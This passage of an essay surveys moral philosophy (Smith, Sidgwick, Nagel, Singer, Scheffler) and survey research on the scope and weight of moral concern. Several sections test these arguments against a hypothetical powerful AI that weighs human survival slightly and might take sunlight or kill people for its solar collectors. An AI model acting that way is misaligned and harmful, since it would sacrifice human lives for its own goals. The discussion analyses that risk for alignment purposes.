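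I doubt that disinterestedness alone establishes Singer's conclusion. It rules out "whatever benefits me is right", but it allows "everyone should put their own family first", which a person could defend without knowing which family was hers. Singer considered a harsher rule, that everyone should pursue their own interests whatever the consequences. He granted that this rule is "not self-contradictory" and that a person could hold it unmoved by any objection. He replied by asking why any group of rational beings would accept a principle that might be disastrous for all of them.

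That is a good reply to people who have to live together, but it has less force against an agent that doesn't need the group. Singer said explicitly that he was discussing how a group might choose its morality, and he left what it is rational for an individual to do for another chapter. He expected the standards of rational, social beings to tend towards impartiality even in a remote galaxy, although the constraints on this tendency could be much stronger or weaker there than among humans. But standards can become impartial without conduct following them, which is roughly what Hume thought had happened in his own society.

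### Consistency reasoning step by step

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar (2012) described a more everyday kind of reasoning, which they called moral consistency reasoning. It involves comparing cases, and could widen concern one case at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* entry presents it as an optimistic response to the idea that people process moral cases in two ways, one fast and emotional, the other slow and more deliberate. On this view, the habit of comparing cases is well suited to dealing with clashes between the two.

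A woman might be angry enough to report her neighbour for kicking a dog but not mind how farmers treat pigs. She might then see a film of sows in crates too narrow to turn round in, and a friend might ask her what the difference is. She needs a difference that matters morally, and she can test each candidate on other cases. She might say that dogs are pets, but she would be just as angry if the neighbour kicked a stray, so being a pet can't be what makes the kicking wrong.

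If every candidate fails, she has two responses that she can't defend together, and this makes her uncomfortable. *Peter Singer*, a summary of Singer's ideas, connects this discomfort with the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people instinctively try to remove inconsistencies. The summary adds that they don't always succeed, because they also want other things. The woman, for example, may want bacon. But if the discomfort is strong enough, she will revise one of her responses.

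Suppose that she would give up £50 a year to protect dogs from cruelty and £1 a year to protect pigs. If she keeps her response to dogs and revises her response to pigs, she should now be willing to give up £50 for pigs as well. So consistency reasoning can strengthen a weak concern, provided that the agent already has a strong concern for something relevantly similar. If £1 had been the most she would give up for any animal, the same reasoning could have extended her concern to hens and fish, but it would not have raised the amount for any of them above £1.

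She might also learn that pigs suffer more than she thought, and then give up more for them than for dogs. But that change would come from what she learned about pigs, and she would still give up the same amount for each unit of suffering she prevented.

But if she has a fixed sum to spend on animals, the dogs will lose some of their share to the pigs, just as the original ten people lost some of theirs to the newcomers in the budget model.

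### Consistency by caring less

Consistency requires only that she treat the two cases alike, so she could give £50 a year for each, £1 for each, or nothing for either. She might decide that she has been sentimental about dogs and lower their amount to £1, which would save her £49 a year, while raising the pigs' amount to £50 would cost her another £49. She could also keep looking for a difference between dogs and pigs that she was willing to call relevant, and if she found one, she wouldn't have to change anything.

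Whether she extends her concern to pigs or gives it up for dogs probably depends on how firmly she holds each response. She would find it hard to watch someone kick a dog and feel nothing, whatever she had concluded about pigs. A strong concern makes her unwilling to restore consistency by giving it up, and it also determines how much weight she gives the new case. A weak concern is easy to drop, and even if she extended it, she would give the new case little weight.

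Chance may also affect where reasoning leads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that arbitrary changes in presentation, such as the order of the cases, affect what people, including professional philosophers, think about hypothetical moral scenarios. If people tend to treat the first case they meet as the standard, someone who starts from caring about dogs may become consistent by caring about pigs too, while someone who starts from not caring about pigs may become consistent by ceasing to care about dogs.

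Outside academic philosophy, arguments also tend to come with personal contact. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, which is notorious for condemning homosexuality and picketing military funerals. She left in 2012, after people she had befriended on Twitter convinced her of the church's faults. Because they were her friends by then, we can't tell from her case how far the same arguments would have moved her if they had come from people she didn't care about.

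### Rights that hold without sympathy

Wider moral concern may not require strong feelings. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that what has grown is a circle of rights more than a circle of empathy. By this he meant a commitment to keep other beings safe from harm and exploitation, however distant or different they are. On that view, people can accept that a stranger mustn't be enslaved without feeling much for him.

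This widens the scope of concern, but it also adds weight, because rights forbid some trade-offs altogether. A surgeon who respects her patient's right to life will not kill him for his organs, even to save five other patients, regardless of how fond she is of him. If weight is measured by what an agent gives up, his right carries a lot of weight with her, since she gives up the chance to save five people.

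Hume saw that rules can protect people where kindness fails. A man's property is supposed to be safe from everybody in every case, although most people feel little or no benevolence towards him. He may be a miser or their enemy, or they may need his goods for their own families, so he would soon lose everything if he had to depend on their kindness. Unlike a budget, a right can also be extended to more people without leaving less for each. If a legislature extends the right not to be killed to a new group, the people in that group get the whole right, and those who already had it keep all of theirs.

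So the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that wider rights can't involve more weight, but it doesn't show how much weight they involve. A surgeon who would never kill her patient may feel no obligation to lend him £10. Most people have no wish to kill anybody, so following the rule against it takes almost no sacrifice. Others obey because they fear prison, and they are giving weight to their own freedom. We learn how much weight people give a right when respecting it requires a large sacrifice and nobody is there to enforce it. If they then start to add exceptions, its weight was limited. A law that forbids only "unnecessary" cruelty to animals already contains such an exception, and someone still has to decide whether cheap meat makes the cruelty necessary.

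An absolute rule against killing humans would protect them from a powerful AI even when a small concern for them would not, because the AI valued energy in direct proportion to its amount. The AI could extend such a rule from some humans to all of them by comparing cases, but this would protect them only if it already held the rule absolutely. If it would break the rule to gain the half a billionth of the Sun's output that falls on Earth, extending the rule to all eight billion people would save none of them.

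### What an agent has to start with

Humans already had a strong concern for some others that reasoning could extend to more. Singer starts from the drive to protect one's kin and community, and parents will give up most of what they have for a child. But much of that attachment doesn't transfer to strangers. A mother who reasons consistently need not conclude that she should love every child as her own, because she thinks that being hers is a relevant difference, and most people agree with her. Hume observed that our sense of duty follows the usual course of our passions, so we blame a father who neglects his child, and also a man who prefers a stranger to his family when their interests conflict. The mother can extend to any child the part of her concern that responds to a child's pain or fear. That part may be a small fraction of what she feels for her own child, but parental love is strong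 enough that even a small fraction of it is substantial.

An AI whose only attachment to humans is weak has no such reserve. Suppose it gives the survival of the people it knows about a weight of one in a million, then discovers a village it had overlooked and finds no relevant difference between the villagers and the others. It would give the villagers' survival the same tiny weight, without raising anyone else's. And if the AI were uncomfortable about treating humans differently from, say, bacteria, the easiest fix would be to stop caring about humans.

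An AI that cares weakly about humans might care strongly about something else, such as other AIs. Whether humans could benefit depends on why it cares about those AIs. If it protects them because they have preferences that can be frustrated, it should find that humans do too, and it could extend its strong concern to humans. If it protects them because they share its goals, humans don't qualify, and it can go on ignoring humans without being inconsistent.

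Strong care for its users would serve better, but it could spread to their neighbours only if the AI's reason for caring applies to the neighbours too. If the AI cares about a user because she can suffer and has plans for her life, the reason also applies to her neighbours, and the AI would find it hard to restore consistency by caring less about her. But if it cares about her because she is its user, it can point to a relevant difference between her and the neighbours, just as the mother can. The two AIs might treat the user in exactly the same way, so a developer who saw only their devotion to her could not tell which would ever come to protect the neighbours.

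Almost any agent has a strong concern for its own goals. If an AI asked why its goals should count for more than a human's similar goals, and could find no relevant difference, it could give the human's goals the same enormous weight. But it could also answer that it and the human are different agents, and that the goals are its own. Anyone can give that answer to any comparison between two people. Humans find it hard to keep giving it because they have to settle their disputes by appealing to reasons that others will accept. An AI that no longer needed to settle anything with humans could keep giving it indefinitely.

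## Philosophical arguments that reasoning raises others' claims against one's own

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), imagined a humane man in Europe who hears that an earthquake has destroyed China. The man expresses sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, perhaps wonders how the disaster will affect European trade, and then goes about his business. He would lie awake tonight if he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he will sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people he has never seen. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing those people to save his finger, and Smith believed that the world had never produced a villain who could consider it.

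Smith wondered why people with such selfish feelings so often act generously. He credited conscience rather than "that feeble spark of benevolence". Through conscience, people recognize that they are each one of a multitude and no better than anyone else in it. They consult their conscience by looking at their own conduct as a fair stranger would. Like Hume, Smith compared this to the way people allow for distance when they judge an object's size. But Hume thought the correction mainly changes what people say, while Smith thought it also changes what they do.

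So a man can give strangers great weight in his conduct while his feelings for them stay weak. His love of "what is honourable and noble" and of the dignity of his own character overcomes his self-love. He differs from John, the vegan who thinks animals don't matter, because his conscience tells him the Chinese matter as much as he does.

The earthquake proves less about his conduct than it seems to. Suppose that a death is as bad as the loss of 500 fingers. If a hundred million deaths trouble him less than one finger, his feelings give each victim a weight below

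1 / (500 × 100,000,000) = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

or one part in fifty billion. His refusal to trade them all for the finger shows only that each one weighs more than that when he acts. A man who gave each stranger a weight of one in a billion would refuse too, and he would do almost nothing for any one of them.

Smith made stronger claims elsewhere in the chapter. He wrote that nobody may hurt another person to benefit himself, even if he would gain much more than the other would lose, so a poor man may not steal from a rich one. He also thought conscience leads people to give up their greatest interests for the still greater interests of others. His example was a soldier who throws away his life when the service requires it. The example doesn't clearly support this, though, because Smith added that the soldier feels his companions would scorn him if he held back.

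Scorn can't restrain an agent that nobody can watch or punish. But Smith distinguished the wish for praise from the wish to deserve it. He thought a wise man is glad to have done something praiseworthy even if nobody will ever know, and a man who is certain his crime will stay hidden is still ashamed of it. An AI that wanted to deserve praise could go on treating humans well after they had lost all power over it.

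But Smith thought that people get their conscience from living with others. Someone who grew up alone would think no more about the merit of his conduct than about the beauty of his face, since he would have no mirror for either. Even a man with a mature conscience can waver when everyone around him condemns what he approves of. An AI that lived only among other AIs might imagine a fair stranger who saw nothing wrong with taking the humans' sunlight.

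### Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

Smith described how conscience works but gave little argument for the judgment that we are no better than anyone else. Henry Sidgwick tried to supply one in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874). He began with prudence. A man who ruins his health for an evening's pleasure is being unreasonable, because the mere fact that a moment comes later is no reason to care less about it. Sidgwick then treated different people rather like different moments in one life.

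1. A person's good on the whole consists of the goods of all the moments of his life, and none of them counts for less merely because it comes later.
2. Universal good consists, in the same way, of the goods of all individuals who can feel.
3. From the point of view of the universe, then, one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.
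4. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, so far as he can bring it about, and not only at one part of it.
5. Therefore, each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, except where he judges it to be smaller, or is less sure of knowing what it is or achieving it.

The second step sets the scope of concern, which includes animals. The third denies that anyone is special, but a selfish man could accept it and go on favouring himself, since he need not take the universe's point of view. Only the fourth step raises the weight of others' interests against his own. Sidgwick found it as evident as an axiom of mathematics and did not derive it from anything else.

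Sidgwick also thought that ordinary people would agree. If someone asked a "plain man" whether it would be right to seek his own happiness at the cost of another person's greater happiness, with no gain to anybody else, the man would say no without hesitating. Sidgwick may be right about what the man would say, but the man might act differently. Sidgwick also softened the practical demand, since he thought that each person usually does the most good by looking after a few people close to him.

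### Nagel's argument from solipsism

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), also discussed prudence before altruism. He wanted to show that one person's pain gives other people a reason to act, whether or not they pity that person or expect anything in return. Suppose a man has caught his hand in a door, and a woman standing beside it could open it.

1. When the man judges that he has a reason to free his hand, he accepts a justification for freeing it, and this can move him to act.
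2. He is one person among others who are just as real, so he must be able to make the same judgment about himself impersonally, without relying on the fact that he is that man.
3. If the impersonal judgment did not include accepting a justification, he would be treating himself as real in a way that nobody else is. Nagel called this practical solipsism.
4. So the reason must hold no matter whose hand it is. Anyone who can free the hand has a reason to do so.
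5. Therefore, the woman has a reason to open the door, whatever she feels about the man.

Others' claims gain weight at the fourth step. If the reason doesn't mention whose hand it is, it can't be a weaker reason for the woman just because the hand isn't hers. The philosopher Adrian Piper explains part of the reasoning in *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. If an impersonal judgment moves a person only when he adds "and that man is me", then the impersonal reason is not what moves him.

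The fourth step is also easy to resist. The man can say impersonally, "That man has a reason to free his own hand, and that woman has a reason to free hers." He then treats himself as one person among others, but this gives the woman no reason to open the door. William Thomas writes in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* that Nicholas Sturgeon refuted the argument so decisively in 1974 that Nagel abandoned it. Thomas tries to revive it by revising Nagel's idea of the impersonal standpoint. Brian Powell argues in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* that any argument of this kind must fail.

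Nagel began with the familiar question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He thought you would resent it as well as dislike it, because you would think the other person had a reason to stop. That seems true of most people. But an AI that disliked interference without resenting it could answer the question honestly without conceding that the other person had a reason to stop.

### Singer's two principles

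Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) about the nine million refugees from East Bengal, and his argument relied on neither the universe's point of view nor a theory of reasons. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost about £464 million, or £52 each, and the world had given about a seventh of the total. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, looked likely to reach £440 million.

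1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money.
4. Therefore, they ought to give until giving more would mean sacrificing something of comparable importance.

This is the strong version. The moderate version has a weaker second premise, that we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer illustrated it with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the child's death would be very bad.

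Singer's pond argument concerns weight as well as scope, though people often remember it as an argument about distance. Singer says it makes no moral difference whether the child is a neighbour's or a Bengali ten thousand miles away, which widens scope. His phrase "comparable moral importance" concerns weight, because it determines how much a person must give up. The strong version gives each stranger a weight of 1, since it requires a person to keep giving until giving more would cause as much suffering to herself and her dependants as it would prevent in Bengal.

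The moderate version of Singer's principle only requires a person to give a stranger's life more weight than things that don't matter much, and it leaves open which things those are. A woman who regards her piano lessons as morally significant can stop giving before she has to cancel them. Singer thought the strong version was correct, but he used the moderate one to show that even a principle few people would reject would transform how the rich live, because they buy clothes they don't need every year and there is always someone else to save.

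Singer also had an answer to Smith, who had mocked moralists for wanting people to grieve for sufferers beyond their reach, because he thought such grief would make the grievers anxious and help nobody. Singer argued that by 1971 relief workers could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could get it to someone on her own block. If conscience restrains people when the happiness of others depends on their conduct, as Smith believed, it now applies to distant famines too.

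### How an egoist can escape

Sidgwick admitted that his argument has a gap. An egoist might say only that his happiness is the ultimate end for him, and then, Sidgwick thought, no reasoning could lead him to care about everyone's happiness for its own sake. The argument applies to him only if he also says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, for example because nature designed him to seek it. Otherwise, one can only show him that treating people well is in his own interest, which might not be true for an AI that had taken control.

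Sidgwick took this seriously. He thought that the difference between one individual and another is real and fundamental, and that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. But he also found the duty of benevolence self-evident. He thought reason would contradict itself unless something such as a just God made duty and self-interest coincide. The first edition of his book ended close to despair, with the words "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos" (quoted in *The sanctions of utilitarianism*).

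Sidgwick later wrote, in a calmer tone, that when duty and self-interest openly conflict, practical reason "would cease to be a motive on either side", and the stronger set of non-rational impulses would decide. An AI that cared slightly about humans would then get no help from reason in the cases where it most needed help.

Sidgwick also concluded that even the utmost development of sympathy, "intensive and extensive", would not make duty and self-interest coincide for most people. His two terms are close to greater weight and wider scope. People feel by far the strongest sympathy for a few others, so if duty required a man to sacrifice his family's happiness for the general good, his sympathy would give him a further motive not to do it.

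G. E. Moore thought Sidgwick had conceded too much. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he rejected as absurd the conclusion that egoism is rational, and asked what it could mean for a man's happiness to be all-important "for him". In Moore's view, if the man's happiness is good, it is simply good, and everybody has a reason to promote it. This is a strong reply to an egoist who claims that his happiness is good, but an AI might want more solar collectors without claiming that they are good, and the reply would then not apply to it.

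John Skorupski denies that practical reason is divided in two. Onora O'Neill reports in *Sidgwick on Practical Reason* that he thinks it contains many principles if construed broadly and only one if construed narrowly. Having many principles might not help much, since some could still favour the agent and others the stranger.

Sidgwick had a better argument against the egoist, though he chose not to press it. If someone may ask why he should give up his happiness for another person's, he may also ask why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. If the self is only a series of feelings, as Hume held, why should he care more about his own later feelings than about somebody else's? This should be a problem for an egoist who thinks that prudence is rational and benevolence isn't.

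In Book 2 of the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Nor is it contrary to reason, he added, to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater. In his view, reason can tell people what is true and how to get what they want, but no desire is irrational in itself. Smith's man would then differ in his passions, not in how well he reasons, from one who would let China perish to keep his finger. Smith came close to agreeing when he called the love of what is honourable "a stronger love".

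### Projects, and a limit on sacrifice

Bernard Williams objected to impartial arguments for another reason. His 1973 critique of utilitarianism describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener man will take the job and speed up the work, so a utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning treats the convictions around which George has built his life as one more item to add up. He later argued that such projects can give a person his reason to go on living at all, and that it is unreasonable to expect him to give them up whenever that would be best from an impartial standpoint.

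Singer accepted that his conclusion was hard to face, but he saw no reason to count that against his principle rather than against our ordinary standards. Those standards also affect what people think they can bear. In a society that considers a rich man very generous for giving 5 per cent of his income, a proposal to give half will sound absurd. And many projects could survive a large donation. George, for example, wouldn't lose his identity by wearing an old coat.

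Williams's objection also applies to projects we might not want to protect. If an AI had organised its whole existence around filling the solar system with collectors, asking it to stop would be asking it to give up everything that mattered to it. Williams was writing about people, most of whom don't think a project entitles them to kill. But a project's importance to its owner doesn't by itself rule out killing for it.

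Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). A person may give her own interests up to M times the weight of anyone else's, so she has to make a sacrifice only when others would gain more than M times what she would lose. In effect, she must give each other person's interests at least 1/M the weight of her own, which is a tenth if M is 10 and a thousandth if M is 1,000.

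To see how much depends on M, suppose again that a death is as bad as the loss of 500 fingers. For the donation, suppose the agent has £30,000 a year, very many people have £500 a year, and the value of income grows with its logarithm. An extra pound is then worth 60 times as much to one of those people as to the agent.

| What the rule says | M = 10 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She must lose a finger to save strangers' lives | If it saves at least one | If it saves at least three |
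| She must die to save strangers' lives | If it saves at least 11 | If it saves at least 1,001 |
| She must give money to people who have £500 | £25,000, leaving her £5,000 | Nothing |
| She may kill a stranger to keep her finger | No | Yes |

With M at 10, she gives until she is only ten times as rich as the people she helps. With M at 1,000, she need not give them anything, because an extra pound is worth only 60 times as much to them as to her. Even then, she would have to lose her finger, or even her life, to save a hundred million people. A small minimum weight can therefore require a large sacrifice when enough lives depend on one act.

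The last row of the table shows a well-known difficulty for Scheffler, which Shelly Kagan raised in 1984. If a person may give her own interests 1,000 times the weight of other people's, the rule allows her to harm others for a small gain as well as to refuse them help. On Smith's account, conscience would forbid such harm. Adding a ban on harming people would solve the problem, but Scheffler doubted that anyone had found a good justification for such bans.

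The rule doesn't determine M. An AI that gives humans a weight of one in a million already follows it, with M at a million. To make that AI kinder, someone would need a separate argument for a lower M.

### What the reasoner has to bring

Sidgwick's argument works only on a reasoner who believes that its own good matters from a point of view other than its own, and that it ought to aim at whatever matters from there. Nagel's works only on a reasoner who thinks that a justification for one person's action must be a justification for everyone. An agent could be very intelligent without holding these beliefs in impartial reasons. Smith's man instead wishes to be the kind of person whose conduct a fair judge would approve.

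Singer assumed that starvation is bad, and wrote that anyone who disagrees "need read no further". His principle tells people only what they ought to do, so it motivates only those who want to do what they ought. His example of a child drowning in a pond relies on a strong sentiment, because almost anyone would wade in before hearing an argument. Singer then reasons by comparing cases, giving the refugee the weight that readers already gave the child.

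An AI might give human survival a weight of one in a million, have no belief in impartial reasons and not care whether it can justify itself to anybody. It could follow the first three steps of Sidgwick's argument and decline to take the fourth. Singer's first premise would seem slightly true to it, since it does care a little whether people die. But it would have only its own values for judging whether its solar collectors were of comparable importance, and by those values the collectors might matter far more than human lives. It would conclude that it ought to save humans when doing so interfered little enough with its other goals, as it would have done without the argument.

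An AI that strongly wanted a fair judge to approve of its conduct would be much safer, provided that the judge it imagined took humans' interests into account. It might give up a great deal to protect humans while feeling almost nothing for them. Its slight care would contribute hardly anything to this behavior, and an AI with the same desire for approval and no care at all might behave just as well.

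Even in people, it's uncertain whether conscience works that way without sympathy. Sidgwick could to some extent distinguish his sense that selfishness is ignoble from his sympathetic discomfort at choosing his own pleasure when it meant pain for someone else. But he found it impossible to say how much force the first feeling would have had without the second.

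## Surveys that measure how widely and how strongly people care

Sidgwick had only his own feelings to examine, but psychologists and economists have since asked many thousands of people whom they care about and how much. Only some of these surveys let us distinguish wide concern from strong concern.

### One total for thirty entities

The psychologist Charlie Crimston and three co-authors published the Moral Expansiveness Scale in 2016. Respondents sort 30 entities into four zones of moral concern. Eighteen are kinds of people, including relatives, co-workers, foreign citizens, refugees, charity workers and murderers. The other twelve are animals, plants and places, such as chimpanzees, bees, rose bushes and coral reefs. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues explain the scoring in *Moral expansiveness short form* (2018). Each zone is worth a number of points, and a respondent's score is the total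 for all 30 entities. Scores can range from 0 to 90, and their American sample averaged about 47.

Suppose Ruth puts her partner, a relative and a close friend in the inner circle and everyone and everything else, including terrorists and apple trees, on the fringes. Paul puts twelve kinds of people in the inner circle: his family and friends, his compatriots, people he admires and people on the margins of society. He leaves the rest outside.

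| Zone | What it means to put something there | Points | Ruth's entities | Paul's entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | Highest concern, and a duty to ensure its welfare | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Outer circle | Moderate concern, and much less sense of duty | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fringes | Minimal concern, and no duty | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| Outside | No concern, because concern would be extreme or nonsensical | 0 | 0 | 18 |
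| Total score | | | 36 | 36 |

Ruth, who cares a little about nearly everything, gets the same score as Paul, who cares deeply about a few kinds of people. Changes in the score are also ambiguous. A nine-point rise could mean that someone moved nine entities from outside to the fringes, which is a change in scope, or that they moved nine that already counted from the fringes to the outer circle, which is closer to a change in weight.

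Crimston and colleagues wanted to capture both how broadly and how intensely people care. A researcher could partly separate the two by going back to the raw answers. For example, Ruth might give points to 30 entities, averaging 1.2 each, while Paul gives 12 entities 3 points each, so both score 36. But the points don't measure how much weight a person gives each entity. Moving an entity from outside to the fringes adds as much to the score as moving it from the outer circle to the inner one, yet someone who puts cows on the fringes has said she owes them nothing. She might give up no more for a cow than someone who leaves cows outside.

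The total also depends on which entities are on the list. People with conservative views on the economy scored lower on the full scale, but not significantly lower on a ten-entity version that left out refugees, terrorists and national leaders.

In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) asked 151 children aged 4 to 10 to place 24 pictures on a mat with three circles, for things they cared about a lot, a little and not at all. Younger children more often cared about something either a lot or not at all, while older children cared at least a little about more things. These differences in intensity and scope cancelled out, so the average level of concern did not change with age.

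Each child then got six stickers and could give some to children who might not get any, while the experimenter covered her eyes. Older children gave more. Once Neldner and colleagues allowed for age, children's overall level of concern did not predict how many stickers they gave. Their concern for humans other than villains did, but the correlation was only 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

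Adults' scores are also only weakly related to sacrifice, though the sacrifice was hypothetical. Crimston and colleagues asked people how many members of a group an evil dictator would have to be about to kill before they would give their own life to save them. The groups included the population of Africa, prisoners in the respondent's own country, chimpanzees and redwood trees. Unlike the zones, this question measures weight. Someone who would die to save 100 Africans but not 10 gives each of them between a hundredth and a tenth of the weight she gives her own life, so her answer provides an estimate of Scheffler's M. The correlation between people's answers and their total scores on the full scale was 0.24, so the scores account for about 6 per cent of the variation in the answers.

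### Moral units, limited and unlimited

Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, gave each of 131 Americans 100 "moral units" to divide among 16 groups. The groups ranged from immediate family, through friends, compatriots, all people, mammals and plants, to rocks and finally "all things in existence". They did not overlap, so units given to extended family did not count towards immediate family. More conservative participants tended to give more of their units to humans, with a correlation of 0.32.

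Because everyone had exactly 100 units, the experiment can show only how people divide their concern. Two people who divided it in the same proportions would give identical answers, even if one cared much more than the other. Anyone who wanted to include animals also had to give fewer units to humans, whether or not caring about animals makes people care less about humans in real life. Waytz and colleagues acknowledged that the limit was artificial.

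So Waytz and colleagues repeated the task with 263 other people and let them hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatives again gave humans a larger share, but the correlation fell to 0.14. The total number of units people handed out was not significantly related to their politics. The researchers concluded that liberals and conservatives differ in how they distribute their moral regard, not in how much of it they have.

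The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. Participants' totals ran from 10 units to 10⁵³, and it's hard to believe that the most generous cared 10⁵² times as much as the least generous. Removing the limit let participants report more concern in total, but a unit could mean different amounts to different people, and they gave up nothing by handing out more. When totals differ this much, a correlation depends almost entirely on the few largest, although the result was the same when Waytz and colleagues left out the most extreme participant.

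Neither version can measure weight in the sense of how much people would give up for others, because the participant is not one of the 16 groups. A man who would not make even a small sacrifice to save his brother could still give his family 90 units.

In the limited version, participants divided the units twice, once as they do in daily life and once as a person ideally should. The two answers did not differ meaningfully. If people already thought they should care more about distant beings than they do, we would expect a gap between the answers, and reflection might help to close it. The result is weak evidence that no such gap exists, since people may describe their own habits as ideal when a survey asks about both in one sitting.

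### Splitting a fixed sum between near and far

*Moral Universalism*, an economics paper by Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021), defines universalism as the extent to which people show the same altruism and trust towards strangers as towards members of their own groups. Participants split a fixed hypothetical sum between, for example, a neighbour and a stranger. The paper states that universalists spread a given "budget" of altruism more evenly than others do, but need not be more altruistic overall.

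In the budget model, someone who has to give all the money away, and cares about both recipients, divides it in proportion to the weight she gives each. If she gives a stranger $260 out of $1,000 and her friend $740, the stranger's weight is 260/740, or about 35 per cent, of the friend's. The split would be the same if both weights were a thousand times larger. So it measures how concern falls off from near to far, but doesn't measure how much weight she gives either person's interests compared with her own.

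Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, put such questions to about 64,000 people in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll. Interviewers asked people to imagine they had earned $1,000, or a comparable amount in local currency, and had to divide it between two others with the same standard of living. One was a stranger from their country, and the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone who shared their religion or ethnic background. Each respondent got two of these five pairings at random. In a final question, respondents divided the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

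About 26 per cent of people split the money equally every time, and 17 per cent gave the strangers a fifth or less. People favoured relatives much more than they favoured those who shared their religion or ethnicity. On average, strangers got about 26 per cent of the money in China, India and Israel and 46 per cent in Ethiopia.

People in richer countries were slightly less universalist. This fits poorly with Powell and Buchanan's idea that inclusive morality is a luxury good, although a country's income is only a rough guide to how safe its people feel. Democracy seems to matter more than income. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups within countries, and migrants from different countries who lived in the same one. In both comparisons, people who had lived longer under democracy were more universalist.

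The religion and ethnicity questions are probably less informative than the family one. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, point out that about 70 per cent of Americans are Christians. When an American Christian splits money between a fellow Christian and a random American, the random American is probably a Christian too, so an equal split may only mean that she treats Christians alike. They also criticise earlier surveys for telling people that both recipients had the same income, since the same income buys far more in a poor country. Cappelen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by specifying that both recipients had the same standard of living.

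In an American sample, Enke and colleagues found that universalists reported donating less money locally but more globally. This looks like the fixed-total row of the budget table, where distant people gain at the expense of nearer ones.

### Social discounting

Measuring the weight people give others against their own interests requires letting them keep money for themselves. In a social discounting task, a participant imagines the 100 people closest to her and ranks them from 1 (the closest) to 100 (someone she barely knows). She then chooses repeatedly between keeping a larger sum and sharing with one of these people. The point at which she stops sharing shows how much she would give up for that person.

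*Social Discounting*, a 2006 paper by Jones and Rachlin, reported that the amount people would forgo to give someone else $75 falls with social distance along a hyperbola:

v = V / (1 + kN)

Here N is the other person's rank and v is what the participant would give up for that person. V is what the participant would give up for someone at distance zero, and k sets how fast v falls as distance increases.

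A woman with a V of $40 and a k of 0.05 would give up 40 / 1.05, or about $38, for the person closest to her. For the 20th person she would give up 40 / (1 + 0.05 × 20), or $20, and for the 100th 40 / 6, or less than $7. Since the other person gets $75 each time, she gives the closest person about half the weight she gives herself and the 100th about 9 per cent.

| | Closest person | 20th person | 100th person |
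|---|---|---|---|
| V = $40, k = 0.05 | $38.10 | $20.00 | $6.67 |
| V doubles to $80 | $76.19 | $40.00 | $13.33 |
| k falls to 0.01 | $39.60 | $33.33 | $20.00 |

When V doubles, she gives up twice as much for everybody. When k falls to a fifth of its original value, she gives up only $1.50 more for the closest person but three times as much for the 100th. Nobody loses, because she makes a separate choice for each person instead of dividing one sum among them.

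Both V and k affect weight, so k isn't quite a measure of scope. The formula never reaches zero, which means all 100 people are within her scope from the start. A lower k gives more weight to the people who had least of it, and can turn a slight concern for someone at distance 100 into a substantial one.

### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Some people seem to have an unusually low k. In *Social discounting and distance perceptions in costly altruism*, Vekaria, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2017) gave the task to 21 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and to 39 others. Each participant made nine choices for each of seven people, at distances from 1 to 100. According to Georgetown University (2017), where the research took place, donors would sacrifice as much for the 100th person as the average participant would for the 20th. If V was the same in both groups, then k ×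 100 for a donor equals k × 20 for the others. The donors' k was then about a fifth of normal, which is the difference between the first and last rows of the table.

Donors gave more weight to strangers' welfare than other participants did, but not because they felt closer to strangers. The researchers had participants place figures for themselves and for relatives, friends, neighbours and others on a screen, at distances that reflected how close they felt to each. Kalenscher (2017), in a commentary in the same journal, notes that there was virtually no difference between the groups.

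He also notes that the money was hypothetical and that donors presumably knew why the researchers were interested in them. People known for their generosity may not want to look mean in front of a psychologist. Using hypothetical money may not matter much, at least for students. Booysen, Moloi and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising the Social Discounting Task*, randomly assigned 117 students to a paid or unpaid version of the task and found only weak evidence that payment changed the results. The donors had also already given up a kidney, so the evidence of their generosity is not only hypothetical.

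Donors' self-reports are less revealing. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, donors who had undergone surgery for a stranger did not differ from other people in self-reported altruism or empathy. On those questionnaires, people compare themselves with an average person, and donors may think of themselves as quite average.

### Whether people with wider circles give more

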